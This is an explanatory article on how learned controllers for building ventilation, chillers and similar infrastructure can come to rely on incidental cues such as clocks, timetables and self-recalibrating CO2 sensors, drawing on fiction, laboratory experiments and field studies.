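# AI control systems that depend on incidental features of physical infrastructure

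## What it means for a controller to rely on an incidental feature

A learned controller sets or recommends the actions of physical equipment, such as fans, chillers or traffic signals, using a model fitted to data. It replaces a rule-based controller, the conventional program of fixed rules that an engineer wrote and can read. A model fitted to data may rely on a feature of the site that merely coincides with the quantity that matters, such as a fixed timetable or a thermometer that reads two degrees high. The controller then works well only while the coincidence lasts. Engineers have documented few field failures of exactly this kind, and one of the clearest accounts comes from a novel.

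### The subway clock and the tanks

In Peter Watts's science-fiction novel *Starfish* (1999), a physiologist named Jarvis describes a "smart gel", a computer built from living nerve cells, that ran the London subway perfectly until the day it failed to start the ventilators. A train pulled into a station fifteen metres underground, the passengers got out, and they suffocated. The gel had learned to start the fans when certain patterns appeared on a digital clock on the wall, because those patterns coincided with the trains' arrivals, and vandals had smashed the clock. Everyone had assumed that the gel was responding to body heat, motion or carbon dioxide.

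The ventilation accident is fictional, and even in the novel it is hearsay, a ten-year-old story that Kita half remembers. Watts lists the real research he drew on at the end of the book, which includes laboratory work on wiring a few neurons into simple logic gates for the gels, but he cites no ventilation accident.

Kita replies that he trusts the newer gels somewhat more, because one has been running the craft that lifts his submersible for most of a year without a mistake. But the subway gel had a perfect record too. A controller that responds to carbon dioxide and one that responds to a clock will both have clean records while the trains run on time, so nobody can tell from the record which one they have.

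An older story, possibly apocryphal, makes the same point. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network correctly sorted even photographs held back from training, but did no better than chance on a new batch. In the original set, all the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions going back to 1992, along with two anecdotes about the 1960s, but found no documented original. The versions disagree about details such as the decade, the army and the weather.

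Branwen's best guess is that the story began with a question from the audience. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles, around 1963, and suggesting that the network being presented had only separated a bright picture from a dim one. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. Branwen would prefer that people use real cases instead of the story, and gives one from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich. Dietterich's student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one box at a time and therefore one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and varied from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that drive the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

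### The control loop

A false cue could enter a building's control system somewhere in the loop between its sensors and its equipment. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows. The building management system, the computer system that commands the building's equipment, collects the readings. A controller compares a reading with a setpoint, the target value that the equipment has to hold, and moves a valve or changes a fan's speed to reduce the difference. The room warms or cools, the sensor takes another reading, and the cycle repeats.

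*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) control, gives typical settings. A rooftop unit holds its supply air at 55 °F (13 °C) all year. The heating setpoint in the rooms is 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 am to 10 pm and 60 °F (about 16 °C) overnight. The heating setpoint already follows a timetable, and nobody would call that a fault.

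Control loops are layered, with simple feedback moving the valve at the bottom and a supervisory layer above it choosing the setpoints. According to Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, a learned controller can tune an existing loop, replace it, work alongside a controller that plans with a predictive model of the building, or choose setpoints and schedules in the supervisory layer.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a supervisory controller tested on the chiller plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The team first fitted the controller's model to logged sensor readings and actions, then refitted it daily. Every five minutes, the controller took in 50 sensor values and sampled about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. It discarded those that the model predicted would break a limit, and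 usually sent the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could alter the command or switch the plant back to the rule-based controller. The team alternated the two controllers by day, and the learned one used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

A feature of the site can change the controller's action only if it affects at least one of those 50 values. The safety checks offer only limited protection, because a command can satisfy the rules and still be based on the wrong cue. In Watts's subway, for example, "fans off" would have been an ordinary command for much of the day.

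### Where learned controllers run in 2026

Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives*, describe adoption in buildings as limited and attribute this partly to the cost of commissioning, the documented testing that shows before handover that a system does what its owner requires. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, cite a review of 80 papers on field demonstrations of advanced control in commercial buildings. Only 34 of the papers covered a whole building, and the other 46 did not explicitly account for heat leaking in from neighboring rooms when they reported savings. In Khabbazi and Kircher's simulated example, a saving of $1.83 in the controlled quarter of a building fell to $0.62 once they counted the extra heating elsewhere.

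Vendors and their customers describe wider deployment. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (2025) reports autonomous control at three pilot grocery warehouses, with more than thirty further sites planned and trials in shops from 2026. A staff profile, Trane Technologies' *How Sajid Combines AI and Ambition to Transform Energy Efficiency at Scale*, reports the same technology in thousands of Dollar Tree stores. Both accounts may be right, since the cost of setting up a controller is probably easiest to spread across a chain of similar shops.

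Software that controls metro ventilation, the setting of the novel, is in regular service in Madrid and Barcelona. The Madrid regional government's *La Comunidad estrena un nuevo sistema de gestión inteligente de ventilación* (2018) describes an adaptive system that controls all 891 fans on the city's metro network and revises their schedule every eight hours. Barcelona's metro operator, TMB, announced a pilot in *The Barcelona metro implements smart ventilation control to prevent infection* (2020). That system now controls 324 fans across the whole conventional network, according to InnoTrans' *AI improves air quality in Barcelona's metro*. Its supplier, Sener, says it uses machine learning.

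AI mostly advises on traffic signals. Google's Green Light system models traffic patterns and recommends timings, which city engineers then put in place. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reports 18 cities, with 114 intersections in Boston. Vancouver's Green Light pilot began in July 2026 and runs to the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. In data centres, Google has used learned control of cooling for years, while other firms are still testing it. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a proof of concept starting in July.

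### Defining reliance by intervention

An incidental feature is a property of the site that correlates with the quantity that matters but neither causes it nor measures it in a way the designers intended. A controller relies on such a feature if its output changes when the feature changes but everything that matters stays the same.

In symbols, let s stand for the physical state that matters: the people on the platform, the heat, the carbon dioxide. Let f stand for the incidental feature, here the clock, and let a(s, f) be the action that results. The controller relies on f if, for some state s, there are two values f₁ and f₂ such that

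a(s, f₁) ≠ a(s, f₂).

For the subway gel, s is a crowded platform, f₁ is a working clock and f₂ is a smashed one. The fans run when the clock works and stay off when it is smashed.

The definition requires a deliberate change because logged data usually cannot show which feature a controller relies on. Suppose trains arrive exactly every ten minutes, whenever the last digit of the clock is zero. One controller starts the fans when carbon dioxide passes a threshold, and another starts them when the last digit is zero. If each arrival immediately pushes the gas past the threshold, the two controllers will give identical commands throughout a month of logs. The logs include no moment when the platform was full and the last digit was not zero, so they provide no evidence of what either controller would do then. If the clock is stopped while the trains keep running, the controllers' commands will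 differ at the first arrival.

Reliance also comes in degrees. It hardly matters if a setpoint shifts by a tenth of a degree when someone renames a meeting room, but it is an emergency if fans stay off when a platform is full. A report of a reliance should therefore give how much the action changes and how that affects the plant.

Sensor errors complicate this definition a little. Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees high and a technician corrects it. The true temperature has not changed, but any controller that uses the reading, even a simple thermostat, will now act differently, so by the definition it relied on the error. The thermostat now holds the temperature its owner asked for, while a learned controller that fitted its choices to the false reading may perform worse than before. That second outcome is a problem for maintenance staff, because a correct repair has made the plant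 perform worse.

### What reliance is not

Many good controllers use a timetable openly. TMB lists expected ridership among the inputs of the Barcelona system, and Accenture (2019), which helped build the Madrid system, lists train frequency and passenger load. These inputs are not incidental, because the designers chose them to predict how many people will need air. Someone can be responsible for them and update them when the service changes. If a controller instead picks up the timetable indirectly, through a clock in a camera's view or a pattern in the hour of the day, nobody knows there is an input to update.

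It is much easier to check whether a controller relies on an incidental feature when it has a short list of declared inputs. Dierking and colleagues propose two controllers that need at most price forecasts, the occupants' temperature preferences over the day, one indoor temperature and two constants. An auditor can review those inputs in an afternoon, but would need longer for a neural network with 62 inputs. In simulation, the better of the two controllers captured 86.6% of the savings available to a controller with perfect foresight under time-varying prices.

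Equipment wear is a different fault. When a fan belt slips, the controller sends the same command as before, but the fan delivers less air. The physical state has changed, so the fix is to replace the belt.

A deliberate attack differs in what the person who changes the feature intends. Watts's vandals broke a clock, presumably without knowing that the fans depended on it. If they had known, it would have been an attack, but the controller's weakness would have been the same.

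Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it now operates in, usually reveals that a controller relies on an incidental feature. The reliance exists from the first day, but the shift may come years later or never. Some shifts don't involve an incidental feature. For example, a controller trained through mild summers may handle a heatwave badly because it has no data on one. Branwen separates shift from overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it fails even on held-back examples from the same source. A model that relies on an incidental feature tends to pass a test on held-back examples because they share that feature, as the held-back photographs in the tank story had the same weather as the rest.

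Branwen also thinks that the tank story exaggerates the danger. Modern image models train on large collections from many cameras and places, so a superficial cue that works in one place fails in others, and training tends to remove it. Each error a system makes in continuous use also becomes a new example that helps correct it. Both arguments are weaker for a single building. The model that Luo and colleagues trained gained about 10,000 examples a month, all from one facility with one set of sensors and one set of habits. Its daily retraining would eventually adapt it to a change at the site, but only after the plant had run under the new conditions, which for a chiller may mean some wasted electricity. Their engineers used knowledge of the equipment to select the 50 sensor values, which probably keeps out many irrelevant cues but doesn't help when a relevant sensor gives wrong readings.

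### Four grades of evidence

Because the vivid cases are so often invented, each case needs a label for the kind of evidence behind it.

| Grade | What it covers | What it can support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Invented events, and stories that nobody has traced to a real one | An explanation of the mechanism | The subway clock; the tanks |
| Laboratory | Real hardware or real data in a setting that researchers control | That training can produce the reliance | Dietterich's insects; evolved circuits that work only near the room temperature of their training |
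| Simulation | A computer model of a plant, a building or a road | How large an effect could be, if the model is right | The two-zone building of Khabbazi and Kircher |
| Field | Equipment in ordinary service | What happened at that site | The chiller plants of Luo and colleagues |

Most of the field evidence shows that learned controllers save energy, which does not establish that they rely on incidental features. The metro announcements from Madrid and Barcelona show that such systems are in service and describe no failure of the *Starfish* kind, but press releases are unlikely to report one. Years ago a forum thread, *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, asked for well-known cases in which a tank-style error had caused serious damage. The replies described a face-tracking camera, email lost to spam filters, and a dog that had been taught to roll over while its owner sat on the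 floor. When the owner gave the command from a chair, the dog shuffled sideways into a wall.

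## How training makes a controller rely on incidental features

A controller fitted to logged data can come to rely on an incidental feature if the data never separate that feature from the one that matters. Training scores a model by how closely it predicts the record. If carbon dioxide levels follow the time of day throughout the log, a model that predicts from the clock can score as well as one that predicts from carbon dioxide.

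### Why the best fit can be a clock

Suppose a ventilation controller has to estimate how many people are on a station platform. The designers installed a sensor, S, for the job, but it is noisy, with a typical error of 60 people. The logged data also include the time of day. Because the trains keep to a timetable, the time alone yields a guess, C, with a typical error of only 20. (The numbers are invented, and this is arithmetic rather than a case.)

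Staff count the people on the platform for a few weeks. A training program then looks for the weight w that brings the combined estimate

wC + (1 − w)S

closest to their counts, where "closest" usually means the smallest average squared error. If both S and C are unbiased, meaning right on average, and their errors are independent, the average squared error is

w² · 20² + (1 − w)² · 60².

With equal weights, the typical error is about 32 people. Moving weight from the sensor to the clock reduces it until

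w = 60² / (60² + 20²) = 0.9,

where the typical error is 19. Taking the clock away would triple the error to 60, so by the only measure the program has, the clock is the most valuable thing in the data. A test on days held back from training would give 19 again, because the same timetable governed those days.

Then a concert brings 400 people at an hour when the clock-based guess is 100. Even if the sensor reads exactly 400, the estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 400 = 130, so the fans run for about a third of the crowd. The best-fitting combination misses by 270 people, while the bad sensor alone would typically have missed by 60.

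The assumption that the clock is unbiased failed on the night of the concert. The clock's estimate was 300 too low that night, though it had been right on average over the ordinary weeks. The best weight on the clock also depends on how correlated the two errors are. If the correlation is one third, that weight is exactly 1 and the fit discards the sensor.

Including a few concerts in the log would help, but less than one might hope. The table is based on the assumptions that every event resembles this one and that the model keeps a single fixed weight.

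| Share of logged moments with such an event | Weight on the clock | Estimate when 400 people are present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 130 |
| 1% | 0.73 | 180 |
| 4% | 0.47 | 258 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 317 |

A more flexible model could learn to trust the sensor whenever it disagrees widely with the clock, but the log would need to contain enough events. Buying a better sensor helps more. With a sensor error of 10 people, the clock's weight drops to 0.2 even if the log contains no events, and the concert estimate rises to 340.

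### Circuits that used the laboratory

In the platform example, the designers supplied the time of day. The clearest physical demonstration of the problem comes from laboratory experiments in which an automatic search found an incidental feature in the room that nobody had supplied. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to produce a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, without the capacitors that normally set the timing.

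The apparatus was a board of programmable switches holding ten transistors, and a PC could rewire it in under a millisecond. The PC ran a genetic algorithm that tested a population of wirings on the real hardware, scored each one, and bred the next generation from the high scorers. A wiring received points for the strength of its output, and more points if the frequency was steady and near the target. Strength counted even when the output was only noise, because Layzell had found that the search never got started otherwise, since ten transistors wired at random almost never oscillate.

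Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. How these circuits worked is still not entirely clear. When the experimenters replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the board did not oscillate. So the successful circuits depended on properties of individual parts that data sheets don't list.

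Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed a weak output signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly wandering frequency. These circuits had apparently become radios. They amplified signals from nearby PCs, which happened to be steady enough over the two-millisecond scoring window to score well. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, and fell again if that person was earthed.

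In earlier experiments, Layzell had also found circuits that used the oscilloscope as a path to ground, through its resistance of 10 million ohms. They stopped working when the oscilloscope was unplugged. In a simulation, the circuit worked with a resistor in the oscilloscope's place, which confirmed the explanation. This should concern anyone who commissions equipment, because a circuit may work during a test only because the test instrument is connected.

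Several of the oscillators ran well until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, and then they stopped, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. When the experimenters loaded the same wiring onto the board again, the circuit ran whether the iron was on or off, so a technician who restarted the system would have found it working without learning why it had stopped. The circuit failed, however, if they set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that it needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only one switching sequence produced. The small electrical disturbance from the iron presumably upset that condition.

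An earlier laboratory circuit came closer to being a useful device. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to configure 100 logic cells in one corner of a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or external timing parts. Each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every millisecond or tenth of a millisecond, and many people thought the task impossible. The search tested 50 candidates per generation, for five seconds each. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit separated the tones without visible error.

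Thompson then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value to see which ones mattered, and only 32 of the 100 did. Some of those 32 had no wired connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggests that they affected neighbouring cells through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit worked only across the 10 °C range of temperatures it was exposed to during the search. A 60-watt bulb beside the chip made the output unsteady for one tone, and opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening made it unsteady for the other. The best configuration scored about 7% lower when it was moved to another part of the same chip. However, another candidate from the final generation scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. Thompson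 proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that relying on a quirk of one chip would no longer raise a candidate's score.

These results do not carry over directly to a cooling plant. The search could wire raw electronics in any way, whereas a building's controller receives a fixed list of readings, sends out a fixed list of setpoints, and cannot add a new input such as an aerial. But the search and the controller's training both score candidates under the conditions present at the time. Candidates can therefore come to rely on any condition that stays constant throughout, such as the oscilloscope being plugged in or the trains in the platform example running on time.

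### The chiller plant model that ignored its own actions

Luo and colleagues, a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, tested their controller at two chiller plants. They selected its 50 sensor values from 176 available measurements. The model used these values and 12 actions, such as water-temperature setpoints and commands to switch equipment on or off, to predict the plant's energy use and 24 quantities that had to stay within limits.

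The team had less than a year of logged data from the rule-based controller, which had run the plant competently. That controller always did the same thing in the same situation, and many of its actions hardly changed in the whole record. The model's error on the logged data was low, but when the team altered the actions in its input, its predictions often stayed the same because it was predicting energy use from the state of the plant alone.

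A small invented example shows why. Suppose a plant's true power use, in kilowatts, is

100 + 0.2 × load + 30 × pumps,

and the rule-based controller always runs two pumps. Every entry in the log then satisfies

power = 160 + 0.2 × load.

The true formula fits this log perfectly, but so does a model that starts from 160 and gives the pumps no effect, and so does one that starts from 200 and has each pump save 20 kilowatts. Nothing in the log distinguishes these three models, but a controller has to compare actions that the log does not contain. If its model gives the pumps no effect, it has no basis for choosing between one pump and two. If its model has pumps saving energy, it will switch on every pump it is allowed to.

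The problem remains when the actions vary by rule. For example, if the rule-based controller starts a second chiller whenever the load passes a threshold, the log will contain records of two chillers running at high load and high power. A model may then attribute the extra power to the second chiller, the load or any measurement that rises with them, such as the outdoor temperature.

Luo and colleagues addressed this by reducing the model's inputs. For each group of predictions, they started with the few actions that engineers knew directly affected the predicted quantities. They then added a handful of informative measurements, leaving out significant confounders, which are quantities to which the model could wrongly attribute an action's effect. This sometimes raised the model's error on the data. The team was right to accept that, because the model's job was to compare actions, and it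 was already clear that a model could have low error on the log while ignoring them.

### Shortcut learning and underspecification

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a wide range of failures under the term "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change.

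In their own toy demonstration, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. As with the tanks, testing on held-back pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule the network learned.

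A model trained to detect pneumonia on real X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

The training procedure tends to lead networks to the easy rule. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the usual scoring function for classifiers makes a network likely to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works, and the usual optimisation methods also favour simple functions. Deleting the input that the rule uses may not be enough. Amazon's experimental hiring tool learned to prefer men, and removing applicants' names did not fix this, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. A ventilation controller without a clock could similarly infer the hour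 from outdoor light or from the morning start-up of other equipment.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-back data, as with the three pump formulas above. Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Many pairs of β and D give the same growth rate and fit the early data identically, but the peaks they forecast can differ by orders of magnitude.

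Large neural networks behave in much the same way. In a laboratory study, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in real retinal images. The models differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. They performed similarly on images from the kinds of camera used in training, but their performance varied noticeably more on images from a new kind. A hospital could not have used the standard test results to choose which model to install.

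Whether a reliance comes from a real advantage in the data or from chance matters in practice to whoever maintains the controller. In the platform example, the clock reduces the error, so any competent training run will put about 0.9 of the weight on it, and retraining on similar data will reproduce the fault. In the pump example, the data don't determine which features the controller relies on, so the outcome depends on the starting values and other arbitrary choices. Two identical plants could therefore end up with different faults, and a controller retrained daily could develop a fault from one day to the next.

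Training several copies and comparing them is a reasonable check for the second kind of problem, illustrated by the pump. Luo and colleagues did something similar at the chiller plants, training networks with different starting weights and data orders and treating disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. But copies that all rely on the clock will all be wrong in the same way on the night of the concert, so agreement among them is not very reassuring.

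### Larger models and more data

Geirhos and colleagues doubted that bigger datasets would remove shortcuts, while Branwen, discussing the tank story, argued that large and varied datasets mostly do. Early evidence partly supported both views. D'Amour and colleagues compared a standard image classifier with a larger one that had first trained on a much bigger dataset. On pictures with badly reduced contrast, the standard model was right 9% of the time and the larger one 46%. But copies of the larger model that performed almost identically on ordinary pictures still differed far more on the degraded ones.

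More recently, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) separated the effect of model size from that of the data. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, they tested 194 public models that match images with text. They measured each model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy on the group of pictures where it did worst, typically one where the usual cues mislead. In their hardest test, a model has to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a traffic light, may both suggest the wrong answer.

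| Rank correlation with | Ordinary accuracy | Worst group, one misleading cue | Worst group, two misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones gained an average of 2.6 points of ordinary accuracy and lost 4.2 points on the two-cue test. That loss is an average of 12 gains and 13 losses, some of them very large, so it is safer to conclude that size has no dependable effect on that test than that it does harm. They also report that models trained on a carefully filtered dataset scored about 79% on the two-cue test, against 54% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the whole gap to the filtering, but the two averages cover different model designs, which may account for some of it.

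None of those models had more than 3.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) covers larger language models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same set of example answers. Those examples contained unintended patterns, such as answers that left out the usual friendly opening sentence when the request included a certain phrase about writing a Python function. All three models learned such patterns. The smallest did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

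Letting a model reason for longer is another way to use more computation, with mixed results. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a 2025 paper, language models had to predict students' grades from facts about them. With more reasoning, some models relied less on hours of study, which predicted the grades, and more on sleep and stress, which hardly did. Claude Opus 4 got worse in this way when it had no worked examples, while Qwen3-32B improved.

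*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines why general-purpose controllers for robot arms still failed outside familiar settings after training on a pooled collection of more than a million recorded episodes. When told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, three of these controllers consistently went to pick up a can of coke instead. The spoon task came from one laboratory's recordings and the coke task from another's, so the controllers could identify the task from the look of the scene and had little need for the instruction.

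Xing and colleagues put a number on this. Take two sets of recordings that share no tasks and no camera positions. Within each set, the task and the camera position vary independently. The strength of the accidental link between task and camera, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

4 / (V + 4),

where V is the total variety within the sets, measured as entropy in bits. If each set contains one task and one camera position, V is 0 and the link is perfect. If each contains four equally common tasks and four equally common positions, V is 8 and the link falls to a third. The number of recordings does not appear in the formula, so a hundred times more data of the same sort would leave the link as strong as before.

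They then tested the idea on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned an existing controller on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. When the camera position didn't match the instructed task, the controller succeeded only 20% of the time and often carried out the other task. Adding recordings of a third task filmed from both positions raised the success rate to 75% and eliminated the confusion between tasks. Generating artificial views from the other camera also helped, raising the success rate to 55%. This was a small laboratory experiment, but it directly varied the supposed cause, and the results matched the theory's prediction.

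Adding variety to the training data can make this reliance worse if each task or site keeps its own fixed conditions. In one simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, and success in unfamiliar combinations of task and position fell to zero. A company that pools logs from a hundred shops could have the same problem if every shop has its own fixed opening hours and way of running the plant. The pooled data would look varied, but a model could still predict a good deal just by recognising the shop. Changing how each shop runs its plant for a few weeks would probably help more than adding another hundred shops.

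There is also some evidence that training against a range of shortcuts protects against others not included in the training. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images on 124 misleading patterns, and found that even the best often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved answers on patterns the models had not seen, but overall performance fell. The platform example suggests why this loss is hard to avoid. A controller that ignores the clock does much better on the night of the concert, but its typical error on ordinary days rises from 19 people to 60.

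At the chiller plants, the model worked better when trained on less data. Even after the team cut its inputs, the model failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, and those pumps draw a lot of power. Luo and colleagues solved this by training only on data from the learned controller, which had deliberately tried a wider range of actions. They discarded the rule-based controller's data, about ten times as much as they kept. They think the rule-based controller's fixed rules had made the number of pumps correlate too strongly with the other variables, but they had no time to compare the versions side by side, so this remains a hypothesis. Varied data like the learned controller's also accumulate slowly, and the facility managers expected it to match the old controller within a few weeks.

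## Timetables, occupancy patterns and sensor errors in buildings and utilities

Anyone who takes over a learned controller can ask what each input stands in for, why the two are linked and what would break the link. Most of the measured errors below come from fixed algorithms, conventional control rules and forecasting models rather than from learned controllers. They still show which links break in ordinary buildings and utilities, and a controller fitted to the same readings would have the same weaknesses.

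### The timetable in the log

In a building's log, the hour of the day can be a proxy for how many people are inside, because they keep office hours, and for what the equipment is doing, because the rule-based controller follows a schedule. *Real-World Data and Calibrated Simulation Suite for Offline Training* (Goldfeder and Sipple, 2024) provides six years of field records from three office buildings in California, and all the recorded actions follow the policy already in use. If that policy starts the boiler just before staff arrive, then boiler starts, arrivals and the time of day are correlated in the records.

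The time of day predicts occupancy only while the tenant's working pattern stays the same. A new night shift or a move to two days a week at home breaks the link even if nobody touches the equipment. The change to summer time can also break it. If the log uses universal time and staff start at 8 am local time, they arrive an hour earlier by the log's clock once local clocks go forward. A controller that starts the heating by that clock will be an hour late. Switching the log to local time fixes this, but the sun then reaches the west windows an hour later by the controller's clock.

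Other stand-ins come from how engineers instrumented the site. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues mention neighbouring air outlets that serve one shared space and have separate thermometers with identical readings. A model can use either thermometer for both outlets, but this stops working if a tenant partitions the space. They also describe field installations where software calculates the heat going into each room from the total heat and the size of the room's inlet pipe, instead of measuring it. That calculation presumably becomes inaccurate if someone adjusts a valve or a valve sticks.

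### Carbon dioxide as a stand-in for fresh air

Many ventilation systems use carbon dioxide to judge whether a room has enough fresh air for the people in it. The link is physical. People exhale the gas, outdoor air dilutes it, and with steady occupancy the level settles where the two balance. Fisk, Sullivan and colleagues (2010), in *CO2 Monitoring for Demand Controlled Ventilation in Commercial Buildings*, give the example of an office that settles at 700 parts per million (ppm) above the outdoor level, which corresponds to about 7.5 litres of fresh air per second for each person. Half the difference means twice the air, so in litres per second

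fresh air per person ≈ 5,250 / (indoor level − outdoor level).

ASHRAE (2025), the engineering society behind many ventilation standards, points out that people emit carbon dioxide at rates that vary with their age, sex, body mass and activity. A carbon dioxide limit that suits an office may therefore be wrong for a dance class. If somebody installs an air cleaner that removes carbon dioxide, the sensor reading no longer indicates how much ventilation the room needs. The reading drops and the ventilation slows down, while most of the other substances people give off stay in the room.

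ASHRAE's 1989 ventilation standard contained a carbon dioxide figure of 1,000 ppm, but later editions dropped it because so many people misread it. Many still take it to be ASHRAE's limit for indoor air, despite years of denials from ASHRAE. In 13 of the Californian buildings that Fisk and colleagues visited, the facility managers could say at what carbon dioxide level the ventilation sped up, and their answers ranged from 500 to 1,100 ppm.

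### Sensors that recalibrate themselves

Carbon dioxide sensors drift as they age, and recalibrating them by hand costs money. Many sensors therefore use the building's weekly routine to correct themselves. Senseair, a manufacturer, explains that its software tracks the lowest reading over eight days, compares it with the 400 ppm expected of fresh air, and slowly adjusts the readings to remove the difference. This works because most buildings empty at some point in the week, and the air inside then returns nearly to the outdoor level. Senseair tells customers they can mount the sensor and leave it alone for 15 years.

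In a hospital ward, somebody is always in. Suppose that the true level there never falls below 600 ppm. (The numbers are invented, and this is arithmetic rather than a case.) The correction treats 600 as 400, so every reading comes out 200 too low. In general, if the true minimum is m,

reading = true level − (m − 400).

A controller that adds fresh air at a reading of 1,000 ppm will now do so only when the true level reaches 1,200, although the display still shows 1,000. If the outdoor air is at 400 ppm, the difference between indoors and outdoors has risen from 600 to 800. By the formula above, each person gets about 6.6 litres of fresh air per second instead of 8.8, a quarter less than the owner asked for.

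A test at handover could easily miss this. Infineon's *Forced compensation scheme and automatic baseline offset correction* (2025) describes a sensor with a similar correction, calculated after each week of operation from that week's lowest reading. A technician who checked a new, accurate sensor during the ward's first week would find nothing wrong, but the first correction could then introduce the full 200 ppm error at once. After that, the correction can change by at most 50 ppm a week, so a sensor that had already settled in an ordinary building would take four weeks to become equally wrong once people occupied the building round the clock.

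The error may also grow past 200 ppm. If the fans slow as the reading falls, they bring in less air when the reading is falsely low at night. The true overnight minimum then rises, and the next correction subtracts more. The error stops growing only when the fans are already at their minimum speed at night.

New buildings can produce the opposite error, making sensors read too high, because concrete absorbs carbon dioxide. Belimo's *CO2 measured values below 400 ppm* describes a small laboratory experiment with two airtight boxes, both starting at about 600 ppm. In the box with pieces of concrete, the level fell below 200 ppm within 48 hours, while in the other it hardly changed. If a self-correcting sensor spends its first week in a closed-up building where the level has dropped to 300 ppm, it will add 100 ppm to every later reading. Infineon's sensor could add the whole 100 ppm in its first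 correction, possibly just before the commissioning tests. High readings waste energy but don't leave occupants short of fresh air. Belimo has a commercial interest in the problem, though the experiment is simple enough that this hardly matters. It sells a competing sensor that uses a second beam of light as its reference and needs no weekly minimum.

Outdoor CO2 is no longer at 400 ppm either. It passed that level in 2013 and reached 426 ppm in 2024, according to ASHRAE, and *Metrological Characterization of Low-Cost CO2 Sensors for Environmental Monitoring Applications* cites a global average of about 429 ppm for one week in 2026. Senseair argues that a baseline of 450 ppm would do no harm, because ventilation control depends on the difference between the empty and the occupied building. That is right if the baseline is outdoor air, since ventilation can't bring a room below the outdoor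 level. The argument doesn't apply to the ward, where the extra 200 ppm is exhaled CO2 that the fans could have removed.

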